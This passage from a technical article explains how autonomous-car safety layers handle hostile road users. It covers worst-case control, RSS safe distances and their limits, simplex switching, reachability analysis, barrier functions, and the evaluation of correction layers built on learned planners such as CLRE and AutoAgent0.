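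Random testing would probably miss this. Suppose each push is 0.3 m, equally likely to go left or right, and U is 0.2 m. The deviation reaches 2.2 m only if all 20 pushes go the same way, which happens by chance in one run out of 524,288, but an adversary produces that sequence in every run.

The same model covers delayed measurements and limits on how long the layer can act. If U is at least W, a layer that works from measurements *d* steps old but keeps track of its own corrections can hold the deviation to (d + 1)W. With W = 0.3 m, a delay of two steps raises this limit from 0.3 m to 0.9 m. A layer with U = 0.3 m that can act in only 10 of the 20 steps lets the deviation reach 3 m.

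### When the push is an acceleration

Other drivers accelerate and brake rather than shift a car sideways by 0.3 m at a time. Being able to accelerate and brake as hard as the adversary is then no longer enough, because the speed difference that builds up during the delay remains until one of the vehicles changes speed to remove it.

Go back to the lane change, and suppose that the ego vehicle has already moved left when it answers the car behind by speeding up. The car behind accelerates at *a*, and the ego vehicle accelerates at *c* after a delay ρ. If *c* is greater than *a*, the gap shrinks by a total of

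½aρ² × c/(c − a)

before the speeds match again. With *a* = 2 m/s² and the 1.55 s that the constant-speed trigger needs, the loss is 7.2 m for *c* = 3 m/s² and 12 m for *c* = 2.5 m/s². For *c* = 2.1 m/s² it is 50 m, which is more than the whole 30 m gap. At *c* = 2 m/s² the car behind keeps closing at 3.1 m/s until it hits.

Even the good case is somewhat unrealistic, because an ego vehicle accelerating at 3 m/s² reaches 123 km/h by the time it matches speeds. A speed limit may therefore end this correction long before the limits of the tyres or engine do.

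### Min-max feedback and tubes

A planner can account for the worst case in two ways, which give 6 m and 0.3 m for the same car in the one-dimensional model.

Open-loop min-max planning chooses the whole sequence of corrections in advance to make the worst outcome as good as possible. No fixed sequence can cancel pushes that are still unknown when it is chosen, so the worst case over 20 steps is at least 6 m however large U is. Such a planner would reject manoeuvres that the correction layer could easily handle.

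Min-max feedback control, which Scokaert and Mayne worked out for predictive controllers in 1998, alternates the choices:

min over u₀, max over w₀, min over u₁, max over w₁, and so on to the end.

When each correction can depend on the pushes before it, the worst case drops to 0.3 m, but a policy for choosing those corrections is hard to compute. Even if the planner considers only the extreme pushes, left or right, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, a little over a million, and it needs a consistent response to every one. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, call finding such a policy "usually prohibitively difficult".

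Their alternative builds on work by Mayne, Seron and Raković from the same year. The planner computes a single nominal trajectory *z* with commands *v*, as if there were no disturbance at all, and a fixed rule ν adds a correction that depends on how far the real state *x* has strayed:

u = v + ν(x − z).

The designer chooses ν together with a set R of errors so that an error in R stays in R after any allowed disturbance. The real trajectory then stays within a tube formed by placing a copy of R around each point of the nominal trajectory. Control engineers call a set robust control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance. In the one-dimensional model, the interval from −r to r is robust control invariant exactly when r ≥ W and U ≥ W, the same condition as before.

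The tube has to fit on the road, and the corrections have to stay within what the brakes and steering can do. Raković and Mayne therefore plan the nominal trajectory under tighter limits. If there is 1 m of room on each side and the tube extends 0.3 m each way, the plan may use only 0.7 m on each side. If the car can move 0.5 m per step in total and the corrections need 0.3 m, 0.2 m is left for the plan.

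The reserve can be large. The worked example is a body whose position and speed are each disturbed by up to 0.5 (the example has no units). The upper limits are 1.85 on position and 2 on speed, and the command is limited to 2.4 in either direction. The example's matrices give a tube that extends 0.925 in position and 1.0 in speed, so the plan can use only half of the distance from zero to the upper limit on each. The corrections may need up to 0.88 of the 2.4 available for the command, or 37%.

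A designer who adds a correction layer to a finished planner can easily skip this tightening. The plan may then already use braking capacity that was meant for the correction.

Tubes are attractive in an adversarial setting because their guarantee holds for every disturbance sequence within the limits. But Raković and Mayne prove it for linear systems, and a designer still has to model the hostile driver's behavior as a disturbance with a fixed bound.

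Driving applications don't always treat the other driver as the disturbance. In *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to the layer that decides when to change lane or stop. This layer uses a simplified model of the car, and the bounded disturbance is the gap between that model and the more accurate one in the motion planner. To allow for this gap, they shrink the sets of states from which the car can reach its next goal and enlarge the sets it must avoid around other vehicles. This extra margin accounts for the simplified model's errors, so it gives no extra protection against a driver who exceeds the limits assumed for other vehicles. They tested the system on small car-like robots.

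### The safe distance in RSS

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye rules, applies this kind of calculation directly to the gap between two cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a single lane in which no car reverses. The car in front brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The car behind notices late, may even be accelerating in the meantime, and then brakes. The gap is safe if the car behind can still stop in time:

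d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f), or zero if this is negative.

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, bᵣ is the least braking it must then apply, and b_f is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

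Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², bᵣ = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) quotes the same three accelerations as example values, with a response time of 0.3 s, which would reduce the distance to 34.1 m.

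In these figures the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. In the one-dimensional model, that would mean U < W and a deviation that grows without limit. The rear car can still avoid a collision because the front car, braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, stops after 2.5 s and can't brake any further. The safe distance is the amount the gap shrinks before the rear car has stopped too.

### The required response and the proof

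A safe distance needs a rule for what to do when the gap falls below it, a situation Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call dangerous. During the response time ρ, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that it must brake at bᵣ or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car in front is an induction over time:

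1. When the rear car first sets off, the gap is safe, and it has not hit anybody.
2. If the gap stays safe from then on, there is no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe before it reached zero.
3. If the gap becomes unsafe, it has only just dropped below *d*. The rear car now responds at least as strongly as the calculation of *d* assumed, so it either regains a safe gap or stops before contact.
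4. Once the gap is safe again and the car is moving, the argument starts over from step 2.

The induction makes the rule easy to use. As Hasuo puts it, RSS reduces future safety to a condition that a car can check now. Engineers can therefore also use RSS to monitor a planner while it runs.

Each step assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the ego vehicle keeps a gap of exactly 40.4 m but the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the figure in the German regulation, the front car stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. The ego vehicle then has 5 m too little room to stop, and it hits the front car at √(2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h.

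The table shows the effects of different assumptions about the front car. The other parameters are unchanged, and the traffic figures assume that cars are 5 m long and all keep exactly the safe distance.

| Assumed front braking, b_f | Safe distance | Impact speed if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 25.4 m | 12.6 m/s | 2,370 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 6.3 m/s | 1,590 |
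| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | none | 1,430 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | none | 1,020 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear driver cannot know how hard the front car can brake, and that if it brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof fails and there might be an accident. Without a limit, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. That seems right to me for liability, since a regulator can decide what a driver is entitled to assume, but a regulated value doesn't limit how hard a hostile driver can brake.

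Stronger braking by the ego vehicle helps. In the 10 m/s² case, the ego vehicle has 60.4 m to stop, and braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² is just enough. At 6 m/s², it stops with 13 m to spare. Hasuo describes bᵣ as the hardest comfortable braking. If so, a car can normally brake harder than bᵣ when someone breaks the assumptions.

The reserve disappears if the designer uses it to shorten the gap. With bᵣ = 8 m/s² in the formula, the safe distance falls to 12.8 m. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is still 5 m too short, but the impact speed is now 8.9 m/s because the ego vehicle, braking harder, is going faster 5 m before it would stop.

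The formula's proof also has a gap. It compares only the two cars' final positions, which is enough only if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that a rear car with better brakes can pass this test and still collide before it stops, because the test doesn't rule out passing through the front car and stopping behind it. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of zero. The corrected one gives about 1.9 m, the sum of the 0.75 m that the ego vehicle gains during the delay and the 1.1 m that it then gains before the speeds match.

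### Why nobody can promise absolute safety

If there is a car behind the ego vehicle as well as in front, and traffic on both sides keeps the ego vehicle in its lane, its free space is the gap ahead plus the gap behind. Braking lengthens the gap ahead and shortens the gap behind by the same amount, and accelerating does the reverse. Only the other two drivers can change the total, so no amount of correction authority can stop them from shrinking it.

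Suppose the ego vehicle has 40.4 m gaps in front and behind, and all three cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car stays at 20 m/s. The free space is gone after 5.3 s, so the ego vehicle will have collided with one of them by then, whatever it does.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car boxed in on a multi-lane road. They argue that ruling out such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They therefore promise only that the ego vehicle will never cause an accident. They base their idea of cause on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

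The weaker promise, which doesn't cover the driver behind, also lets the ego vehicle check each nearby car separately, even if the drivers ahead and behind are both hostile. In RSS, the ego vehicle works out the limit each car places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. On a single lane these limits can't conflict, because each is a maximum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a duty to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind could create a conflict, since the car ahead might be braking at the same moment.

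### The lane change under RSS

On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The safe sideways distance is calculated like the lengthwise one. It must leave a small gap between the cars even if both drift towards each other for the response time before braking sideways. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the sideways distance, any car moving sideways towards the other must stop that sideways movement.

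With the parameters used above, a car travelling at 25 m/s must stay 58 m behind another at the same speed. The lane change left 30 m, so the lengthwise distance is unsafe from the start. Once the ego vehicle also gets too close sideways, it has to stop moving left, even if the driver behind has done nothing wrong. But raising only the assumed braking of the driver behind from 4 to 6.1 m/s² reduces the required distance to 29 m, and RSS then permits the manoeuvre.

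Once the ego vehicle has legitimately moved over, the driver behind has a duty to brake, which a hostile driver will ignore. The problem is worse with oncoming traffic, where the safe distance assumes that both cars brake. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need 131 m between them if each brakes at 4 m/s². If the oncoming driver never brakes, the ego vehicle can stop within its half of that distance and still be hit.

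When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS also requires the ego vehicle to avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. To find an evasive manoeuvre, the vehicle assumes that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or keep slowing until it stops. This is the same kind of fixed forecast that the open-loop planner started with. It would fit the driver in the lane change, who accelerates steadily at 2 m/s², but not a driver who changes course in response to the evasion. The evasive rule is a best effort against drivers who break the rules, whom the safety proof does not cover.

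### Friction, slope and measurement error

Koopman and colleagues raise a different set of objections, about the road and the ego vehicle's own brakes. (Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the study, and Weast worked there.) They computed safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 0.3 g during it, where *g* is 9.8 m/s². These are some of their results, using the worst case in each range:

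| Front car's hardest braking | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | at 0.3–0.4 g | at 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| Above 1 g | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

The distances in their full table range from 1.4 m to 727.2 m. The ego vehicle's grip matters more than the front car's. Removing the 1 g limit on the front car adds 32 m to the 40.5 m in the table, but reducing the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking from 0.6 g to 0.3 g adds 60 m. On ice, the distance exceeds half a kilometre almost regardless of which vehicle is in front.

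A descent has a similar effect, since gravity pulls the car downhill and the tyres press less firmly on the road. A 10% descent reduces braking of 4 m/s² to 3.0 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² to 7.0 m/s², which raises the safe distance at 20 m/s from 40.4 m to 55 m. An ego vehicle that kept the flat-road distance would hit the front car at 9.4 m/s, even though the front driver broke no RSS rule.

Cornering also reduces the grip available for braking. In the usual idealisation, a tyre that can supply 8 m/s² in total and is using 5 m/s² to hold a curve has √(64 − 25) = 6.2 m/s² left for braking. So a correction layer can't count on full braking and full steering at the same time.

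Measurement errors also increase the distance needed. In the 40.4 m example, an ego vehicle that is going 1 m/s faster than it measures needs nearly 6 m more, and one that overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s needs about 2.4 m more. Designers can add a margin for errors of known size, but Koopman and colleagues point out that sensor errors have no strict maximum. There is always some probability of a run of bad readings, and taking enough readings to push it below, say, one in a billion per hour may take longer than the car has. They also list conditions that change during braking, such as brakes that fade or a front car that stops on cleared tarmac while the car behind is on ice.

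Koopman and colleagues reject assuming the worst about everything, because other road users would not tolerate a kilometre of empty road in front of a car on a warm summer day. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already noted that the parameters trade soundness against usefulness, and that they can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues build on this by dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat, or steep with possible ice. Each region has its own limits and its own proof, and the car switches between regions as its estimate of the conditions changes.

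The scheme moves the uncertainty into the choice of region. This helps in ordinary traffic, because the car can use a map, the temperature and the weather forecast to choose cautiously, and can slow down before a bridge that may have frozen. It helps less against an adversary, because a hostile driver can't make the road icy but can choose when to brake, so the estimate has to be right at the worst moment of the journey.

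## Building the correction layer

Even when a calculation shows that some correction would avoid a collision, the car needs software that can find this correction in time and override the planner, whatever the planner outputs. Engineers call this software a safety filter. It passes on the planner's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Its designers have to decide what triggers the filter, what it may command, what to assume about other road users, and when to return control to the planner.

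The trigger can depend on the car's current state, the proposed trajectory, or the planner's confidence. A check on the current state needs no forecast of the plan, but it has to fire early enough for the correction to work. A check on the trajectory gives more warning but depends on an accurate forecast. Confidence is the weakest of these signals. *AutoAgent0* includes a comparison with a monitor that slowed the car when the planner gave its candidate trajectories similar scores. To avoid false alarms, the monitor required three high-risk readings in a row. In one simulated encounter the warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian. Such a monitor would also not fire when the planner is confident in a wrong forecast.

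The simplest command is to brake in lane, but during the lane change, braking brings the car behind closer. Steering adds options but can also cause new kinds of crashes. The same study tested a learned planner with each of two predictive controllers, one that could only change speed and one that could also steer. With steering, the share of routes driven successfully rose from 48.8% to 56.3%, but the driving score, which multiplies route completion by penalties for collisions and other infractions, fell from 67.7 to 62.7. Without either controller, the planner succeeded on 63.8% of the routes.

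What the filter assumes about others should not come from the planner, or it will approve the planner's mistakes.

Handing control back to the planner is hard because the planner's own proposal caused the intervention. *AutoAgent0* counts a recovery as successful only if the planner then drives for five seconds without another intervention. In its standard configuration, 67.4% of the recoveries with a clear outcome met that test.

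### Simplex: a switch between two controllers

In the simplex architecture, an unverified controller and a verified one run side by side, and a switch decides which of them drives. The unverified controller can be a learned planner that nobody fully understands. The verified one does something simple enough to prove safe, such as braking in lane. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, write the switching rule as

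u = the planner's command if V(x) ≥ δ, and the verified controller's command otherwise.

V(x) is the safety margin in state *x*, and δ is a buffer. RSS provides both the switch and the verified controller. Its margin is the actual gap minus the safe distance, and its controller carries out the required response.

This design is appealing because its safety proof doesn't depend on the planner. The planner can be arbitrarily bad as long as the switch acts while the verified controller can still avoid a collision. The safety guarantee holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits, the sensors are right, and the buffer covers everything that can happen before the brakes respond. In the example with two cars at 20 m/s, a detector and switch that add 0.2 s to the response time raise the safe distance from 40.4 m to 46.7 m. The added computation is negligible, at one formula per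 nearby road user.

A plain switch between the planner and the verified controller tends to alternate rapidly. Suppose the planner commands acceleration and the verified controller commands braking. The car brakes until the gap is just safe, then the planner takes over and accelerates until the gap is unsafe and the car brakes again. The standard remedy is hysteresis, where the switch returns control to the planner only when the margin is clearly larger than the one that triggered the fallback, or after a minimum time. This makes the ride smoother but keeps the car in its fallback mode for longer.

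The switch's decision also needs to be final. *AutoAgent0* tested an RSS layer that could request braking, but its trajectory replaced the planner's only if it scored higher on a scale that rewarded both progress and safety. When animals crossed the road in one simulation, RSS requested braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher, so the car drove on, braked later, and still had a collision. Over 160 routes, adding this layer raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but cut the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. These results are weak evidence of how RSS would perform with a switch whose decision is final, because the tested layer's braking requests could be rejected.

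### Verified fallback trajectories

A fixed response such as braking in lane can be the wrong one. The alternative is to compute a new fallback trajectory in every planning cycle, tailored to the current traffic, and to check it before the car needs it. The method works as follows:

1. For each road user, compute every position that it could reach at each moment within the assumed limits and traffic rules.
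2. Check that the first part of the new plan avoids all of these positions.
3. From the end of that part, find a trajectory that brings the car to a safe stop and also avoids them.
4. If both checks succeed, drive the first part and store the fallback. If either fails, reject the new plan and carry on with the last verified one, including its fallback if no better plan turns up in time.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts with a verified way to stop and replaces it only with another verified one. A failed search for a replacement therefore causes an unnecessary stop rather than a collision.

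These sets grow quickly. If a car may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s², the stretch of road its front bumper might occupy is 6 m long after one second, 24 m after two and 54 m after three. A planner that had to avoid such sets over its whole horizon would find few gaps in ordinary traffic. The method requires only a short first part of the plan and a fallback to avoid them, so the rest of the plan can use optimistic assumptions.

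Zheng and colleagues attribute this approach to work by Pek and Althoff. The strict version requires a set of states from which the car can stay safe forever, which takes too long to compute while driving. In 2018 Pek and Althoff proposed computing a smaller, conservative set online. In 2021 they built a verification method on convex optimisation, a class of problems that computers solve quickly and reliably. The method only has to find one trajectory to a safe state within a finite time. The car still has to predict the sets and solve for a fallback in every cycle, so this takes far more computation than an RSS check.

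The guarantee holds only if other drivers obey the rules assumed in step 1. Suppose the speed limit in the lane change is 90 km/h and the car behind is already doing 90. Its driver accelerates anyway, which the set of lawful motions doesn't include. The verified trajectory then relies on nearly the same assumption as the original constant-speed forecast. A designer can drop a rule for any driver who has visibly broken it, but by then the automated car may be well into the manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues make the related criticism that the fallback manoeuvre might itself provoke a collision when others don't follow the assumed rules.

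The safe stop is also open to question. The usual aim is a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. If there is no shoulder and the car stops in a motorway lane, it has met its own safety requirements, but someone may still drive into it.

### Reachability: computing the safe set as a game

Verifying a fallback proves that one escape exists. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the encounter as a zero-sum game and calculates the whole safe set, which contains every state from which the ego vehicle can avoid a collision whatever the adversary does within stated limits.

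Let ℓ(x) be a margin that is negative when the ego vehicle is in a collision. Start with V₀ = ℓ and repeat

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }.

Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin over the next *k* steps if both sides play optimally. As *k* grows, the values converge, and the safe set consists of the states where the limit is at least zero. In continuous time, the same idea leads to a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation.

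The one-dimensional model illustrates the recursion. A car has 1 m of room on each side, the adversary can push it 0.3 m per step, and the layer can correct 0.2 m per step. At first, every position within 1 m of the center counts as safe. The first pass shrinks this to 0.9 m, because from any point further out a push could put the car over the edge despite the correction. Each pass removes another 0.1 m. After eight passes only 0.2 m is left on each side, and the ninth removes the rest, so no starting position is safe in the long run. If the layer can instead correct 0.3 m per step, the first pass removes nothing and the full width is safe.

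The set determines which corrections the filter allows. If corrections are limited to 0.3 m, the planner may move the car up to 0.2 m outwards when it is 0.5 m off centre. At 0.7 m, the filter blocks any outward movement, and at 1 m it allows only the full 0.3 m correction back towards the centre. It leaves permitted corrections unchanged.

If the model and limits are right, this is the best guarantee available, because no other filter with the same authority could keep the car safe from more states. It also takes the most computation. According to Zheng and colleagues, exact computation is impractical with about five or more state variables, unless the designer can split the problem into smaller ones. Two cars already need five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. With 50 grid values for each, that makes about 310 million cells. A third car adds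 four variables and multiplies the number of cells by about six million. The computation happens in advance, so the car only has to look up a value while driving.

Designers therefore tend to solve the game for the ego vehicle and one other vehicle, then apply the result to each nearby vehicle in turn. This again assumes a single hostile agent, so if the lorry ahead brakes while the car behind accelerates, the two results may give opposite corrections.

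The method can also be too cautious. If it assumes every nearby driver might do the worst thing possible, a car in dense traffic may find no acceptable way forward, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. Setting the assumed limits on other drivers' behavior too narrowly is worse, because the car will then look up an unsafe state and find it marked safe.

### An adversarial road

The adversary in such a game can be the unseen road, as in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (Liniger and van Gool, 2020). A planner knows the road only up to the end of its planning horizon, and a sharp bend just beyond might be impossible to take at the current speed. Liniger and van Gool therefore include an opponent that tries to force the car off the road by choosing the road's curvature at every moment, up to a maximum κ_max.

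One safe set for this game has a simple formula. The car must be inside its lane and point along the road, its steering must be able to follow the tightest bend, and its speed must satisfy

v ≤ √(a_max(1 − |d|κ_max)/κ_max),

where *d* is the car's distance from the reference path and a_max is the limit on acceleration. From any such state the car can hold its speed and steer with the road forever. With an illustrative limit of 3 m/s² and bends no tighter than a 50 m radius, a car on the reference path can do 12.2 m/s, or 44 km/h.

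Liniger and van Gool use the set as a terminal constraint, so every plan must end inside it. A common alternative is to make every plan end at a standstill, which at 12.2 m/s and 3 m/s² requires a plan at least four seconds long. In their simulations, planners with the new constraint completed city and country roads with horizons too short for the comparison methods. Liniger and van Gool also computed a larger safe set on a grid and trained a neural network to approximate it. The approximation was close, but small errors near the boundary can cause the network to classify unsafe states as safe.

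In this game the controller knows the current curvature before it chooses the steering angle. That is reasonable for the piece of road under the wheels, but the controller cannot see another driver's next move. In the one-dimensional model with corrections of 0.2 m, a car that starts in the centre would stay on the road for ten pushes instead of eight if the controller saw each push before correcting it. A safe set computed on the assumption that the controller sees each move first would be too large to use against a hostile driver. In any case, the guarantee from the road game does not cover other vehicles.

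### Someone behind the lorry

With a hidden road user, the ego vehicle plays a game without knowing where its opponent is, or whether there is one. A planner that avoids every place a hidden person might reach can be too cautious to pass a parked van. If a pedestrian behind the van may run at 3 m/s, the region they might reach extends 9 m from the van after three seconds and covers the whole lane. A car that needs three seconds to reach the van then can't plan to pass it, even though it would see the pedestrian emerge long before it arrived.

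*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) accounts for this future observation by splitting the game in two. While the opponent is hidden, the two sides play an open-loop game, in which the ego vehicle has to commit to a trajectory and the opponent may choose the worst possible reply to it. Once the opponent comes into view, they play a feedback game, in which both can react to each other at every moment.

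Solving the feedback game backwards gives a "capture basin", the set of situations in which the opponent can force a collision whatever the ego vehicle does. The opponent can win only by entering that basin unseen. To check a trajectory, the planner tracks where an opponent could still be hiding at each point along it, given what the sensors would have seen by then. If any of these hiding places would put the opponent in the capture basin, the planner rejects the trajectory.

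As a result, the car actively looks around obstacles. Before overtaking a lorry on an undivided road, it can slow down and edge out far enough to see the oncoming lane, as long as it could still return to its own lane. This manoeuvre has no benefit under a planner that avoids all reachable positions, because such a planner doesn't account for what the car will see later.

The guarantee assumes that the sensors detect everyone within their field of view. Zhang and Fisac include only one hidden adversary in the game. For any others, the planner avoids everywhere they might reach, as older methods do. This keeps the guarantee but brings back the caution of those methods, so on a street with parked cars on both sides, the benefit depends on which gap the planner picks for the game.

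### Control barrier functions

A reachability filter does nothing until the car is close to the boundary of the safe set, and may then intervene abruptly. A control barrier function limits how fast the car may approach that boundary. The designer chooses a function B(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge, and requires at every step that

B(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)B(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

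If γ is 0.1, the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step, so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² over the permitted commands u, subject to the inequality above.

Zheng and colleagues give this version without an adversary. Against a hostile road user, the inequality must hold for every move *w* the designer considers possible.

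In the one-dimensional model, suppose pushes and corrections are each at most 0.3 m, and let B be the distance to the edge. A car 0.5 m off centre has B = 0.5 m. With γ = 0.4, B must be at least 0.3 m after the worst push, so the filter has to move the car at least 0.1 m inwards. If the planner commands a move of 0.1 m outwards, the filter replaces it with a move of 0.1 m inwards. The reachability filter would have allowed the planner's command.

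The correction takes very little computation while driving. With a suitable model, the optimisation is a quadratic program with two unknowns (acceleration and steering) and one constraint for each nearby road user. The hard part is finding a valid B, one for which a permitted command always exists. With γ = 0.2, the optimisation has no solution for the model car even when the car is safe in the middle of its lane. Its margin there is 1 m and may fall only to 0.8 m, but a single push removes 0.3 m.

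Two road users can also make the problem unsolvable. If the barrier for the lorry ahead requires braking of at least 3 m/s² and the barrier for the car behind permits at most 1 m/s², no command satisfies both. Zheng and colleagues warn that an invalid barrier can leave the filter without a permitted command during an aggressive cut-in, when the car most needs one. The design must specify what the car does in that case. Some filters relax the constraints and penalise violations, but this removes the guarantee. Backup barrier functions, which Chen, Jankovic and colleagues proposed in 2021, keep the car within reach of a fixed backup manoeuvre, so that a solution always exists under the stated assumptions, but they leave the car a smaller region in which to drive.

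Barrier filters can also chatter, switching commands rapidly near the boundary. A valid barrier proves safety only for the model in *f*. If the road is icy and the model is built for dry tarmac, the optimisation will return a command that the tyres can't deliver.

### Layers on learned planners

Proofs of this kind need an explicit model of the car and its surroundings, but a learned planner outputs a trajectory and perhaps some forecasts. The main question about the two 2026 layers built around such planners is how much of what they check comes from the planner itself.

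*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (CLRE) starts from the planner's three-second trajectory. It uses eight starting guesses, such as braking, continuing or moving sideways, to search for trajectories that balance progress against conflicts with other road users. Its rectangle test then discards any trajectory that comes within 5 cm of another road user, and the car follows the best one remaining.

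The rectangles move according to the planner's own forecasts. For each road user, CLRE uses only the most probable forecast. Its developers tried checking against every forecast with a probability of at least 10%, but the share of cases with no acceptable trajectory rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they went back to one. This compromise is understandable for ordinary traffic, but it leaves a serious gap against a hostile driver, who can choose the second most likely action.

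A forward-facing radar gives CLRE one check that doesn't depend on the planner. When the gap to an object ahead is shrinking, the radar layer caps the car's speed so that it could stop for a stationary object at that distance. With the published settings and an object 30 m away, the cap is 13.5 m/s. This is cautious if the object is driving in the same direction as the car, but too high if it is oncoming. The radar does not cover the sides or the rear, so it would miss the car behind in the lane change.

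If no trajectory passes the test, the car follows the centre of its route at the speed it had when the search failed. It slows down only if the radar layer intervenes. Maintaining speed is a strange backup when every option appears to lead to a collision, and nobody has verified that it is safe.

CLRE still helps a weak planner considerably. On 220 simulated routes with a planner called VAD, the driving score rose from 42.3 to 55.9, and collisions fell from 117 to 97, or from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. The developers also removed parts of the system one at a time on 36 of the routes:

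| Version | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the rectangle test | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without the radar and braking layer | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |
| Without the reward for progress | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |

The forecast-based test and the radar and braking layer are about equally useful here, though the numbers are small. The last row shows that collision counts can mislead, since a car that stalls before reaching the conflict can't crash in it. Something similar may have happened with another planner, DriveTransformer. On 11 routes, CLRE cut its collisions from 20 to 5, but average route completion also fell, from 85% to 71%.

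In its present form, CLRE is too slow for a real car. VAD takes 132 ms per step and CLRE adds 100 ms, while control at 20 Hz allows only 50 ms. The simulator pauses during this computation, so the test results do not include the effect of the delay.

*AutoAgent0* is more independent. Besides using its separate detector, it compares camera and lidar evidence and makes its own forecasts. Its verifier gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1:

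score = NC × DAC × TTCᵥ × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK)/12.

NC checks for predicted collisions, DAC for leaving the drivable area, and TTCᵥ for a short time to collision with a pedestrian. A zero in any of them rejects the trajectory. The terms in brackets reward progress, lane keeping and a sufficient time to collision with any road user. A trajectory needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass, so one that fails the time-to-collision test against a vehicle can still pass with a score of up to 7/12, or 0.58. Raising the threshold to 0.60 makes that test compulsory. On a sample of 34 routes, this cut collisions from two to one but raised the number of routes that ran out of time from two to eight.

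If the verifier rejects all of the planner's trajectories, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input) looks at the scene and picks one of fifteen manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. The software generates concrete trajectories for it, and these also have to pass the verifier. If none does, the car brakes. These are the results for a planner called SparseDriveV2 on a benchmark of unusual situations, as the developers added one part after another:

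| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected detections as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well (full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect detections | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The verifier and braking alone prevented most collisions but left more cars stranded. Adding the recovery manoeuvres got the cars moving again but nearly tripled the collision rate from its lowest point. The configuration in the third row is therefore the best choice if the main concern is avoiding collisions.

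Corrections seem to help more when the checker's perception is independent of the planner's, although the evidence is indirect. The separate detector in *AutoAgent0* is adapted from another driving system, BridgeDrive, so planner and checker shared much of their perception when *AutoAgent0* supervised BridgeDrive. The share of successful routes rose by only 5 percentage points in that case, compared with 20 for SparseDriveV2 and 37 for UniAD. But BridgeDrive was also the best of the three planners and had the least room to improve.

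The verifier's forecasts are independent of the planner, but they don't account for adversarial driving. They hold every other vehicle's current steering and acceleration constant, so the verifier can't protect against a driver who waits until the trajectory is approved and then accelerates. CLRE and AutoAgent0 both check a trajectory against only one predicted future per vehicle, and neither study trained an opponent to defeat the correction layer.

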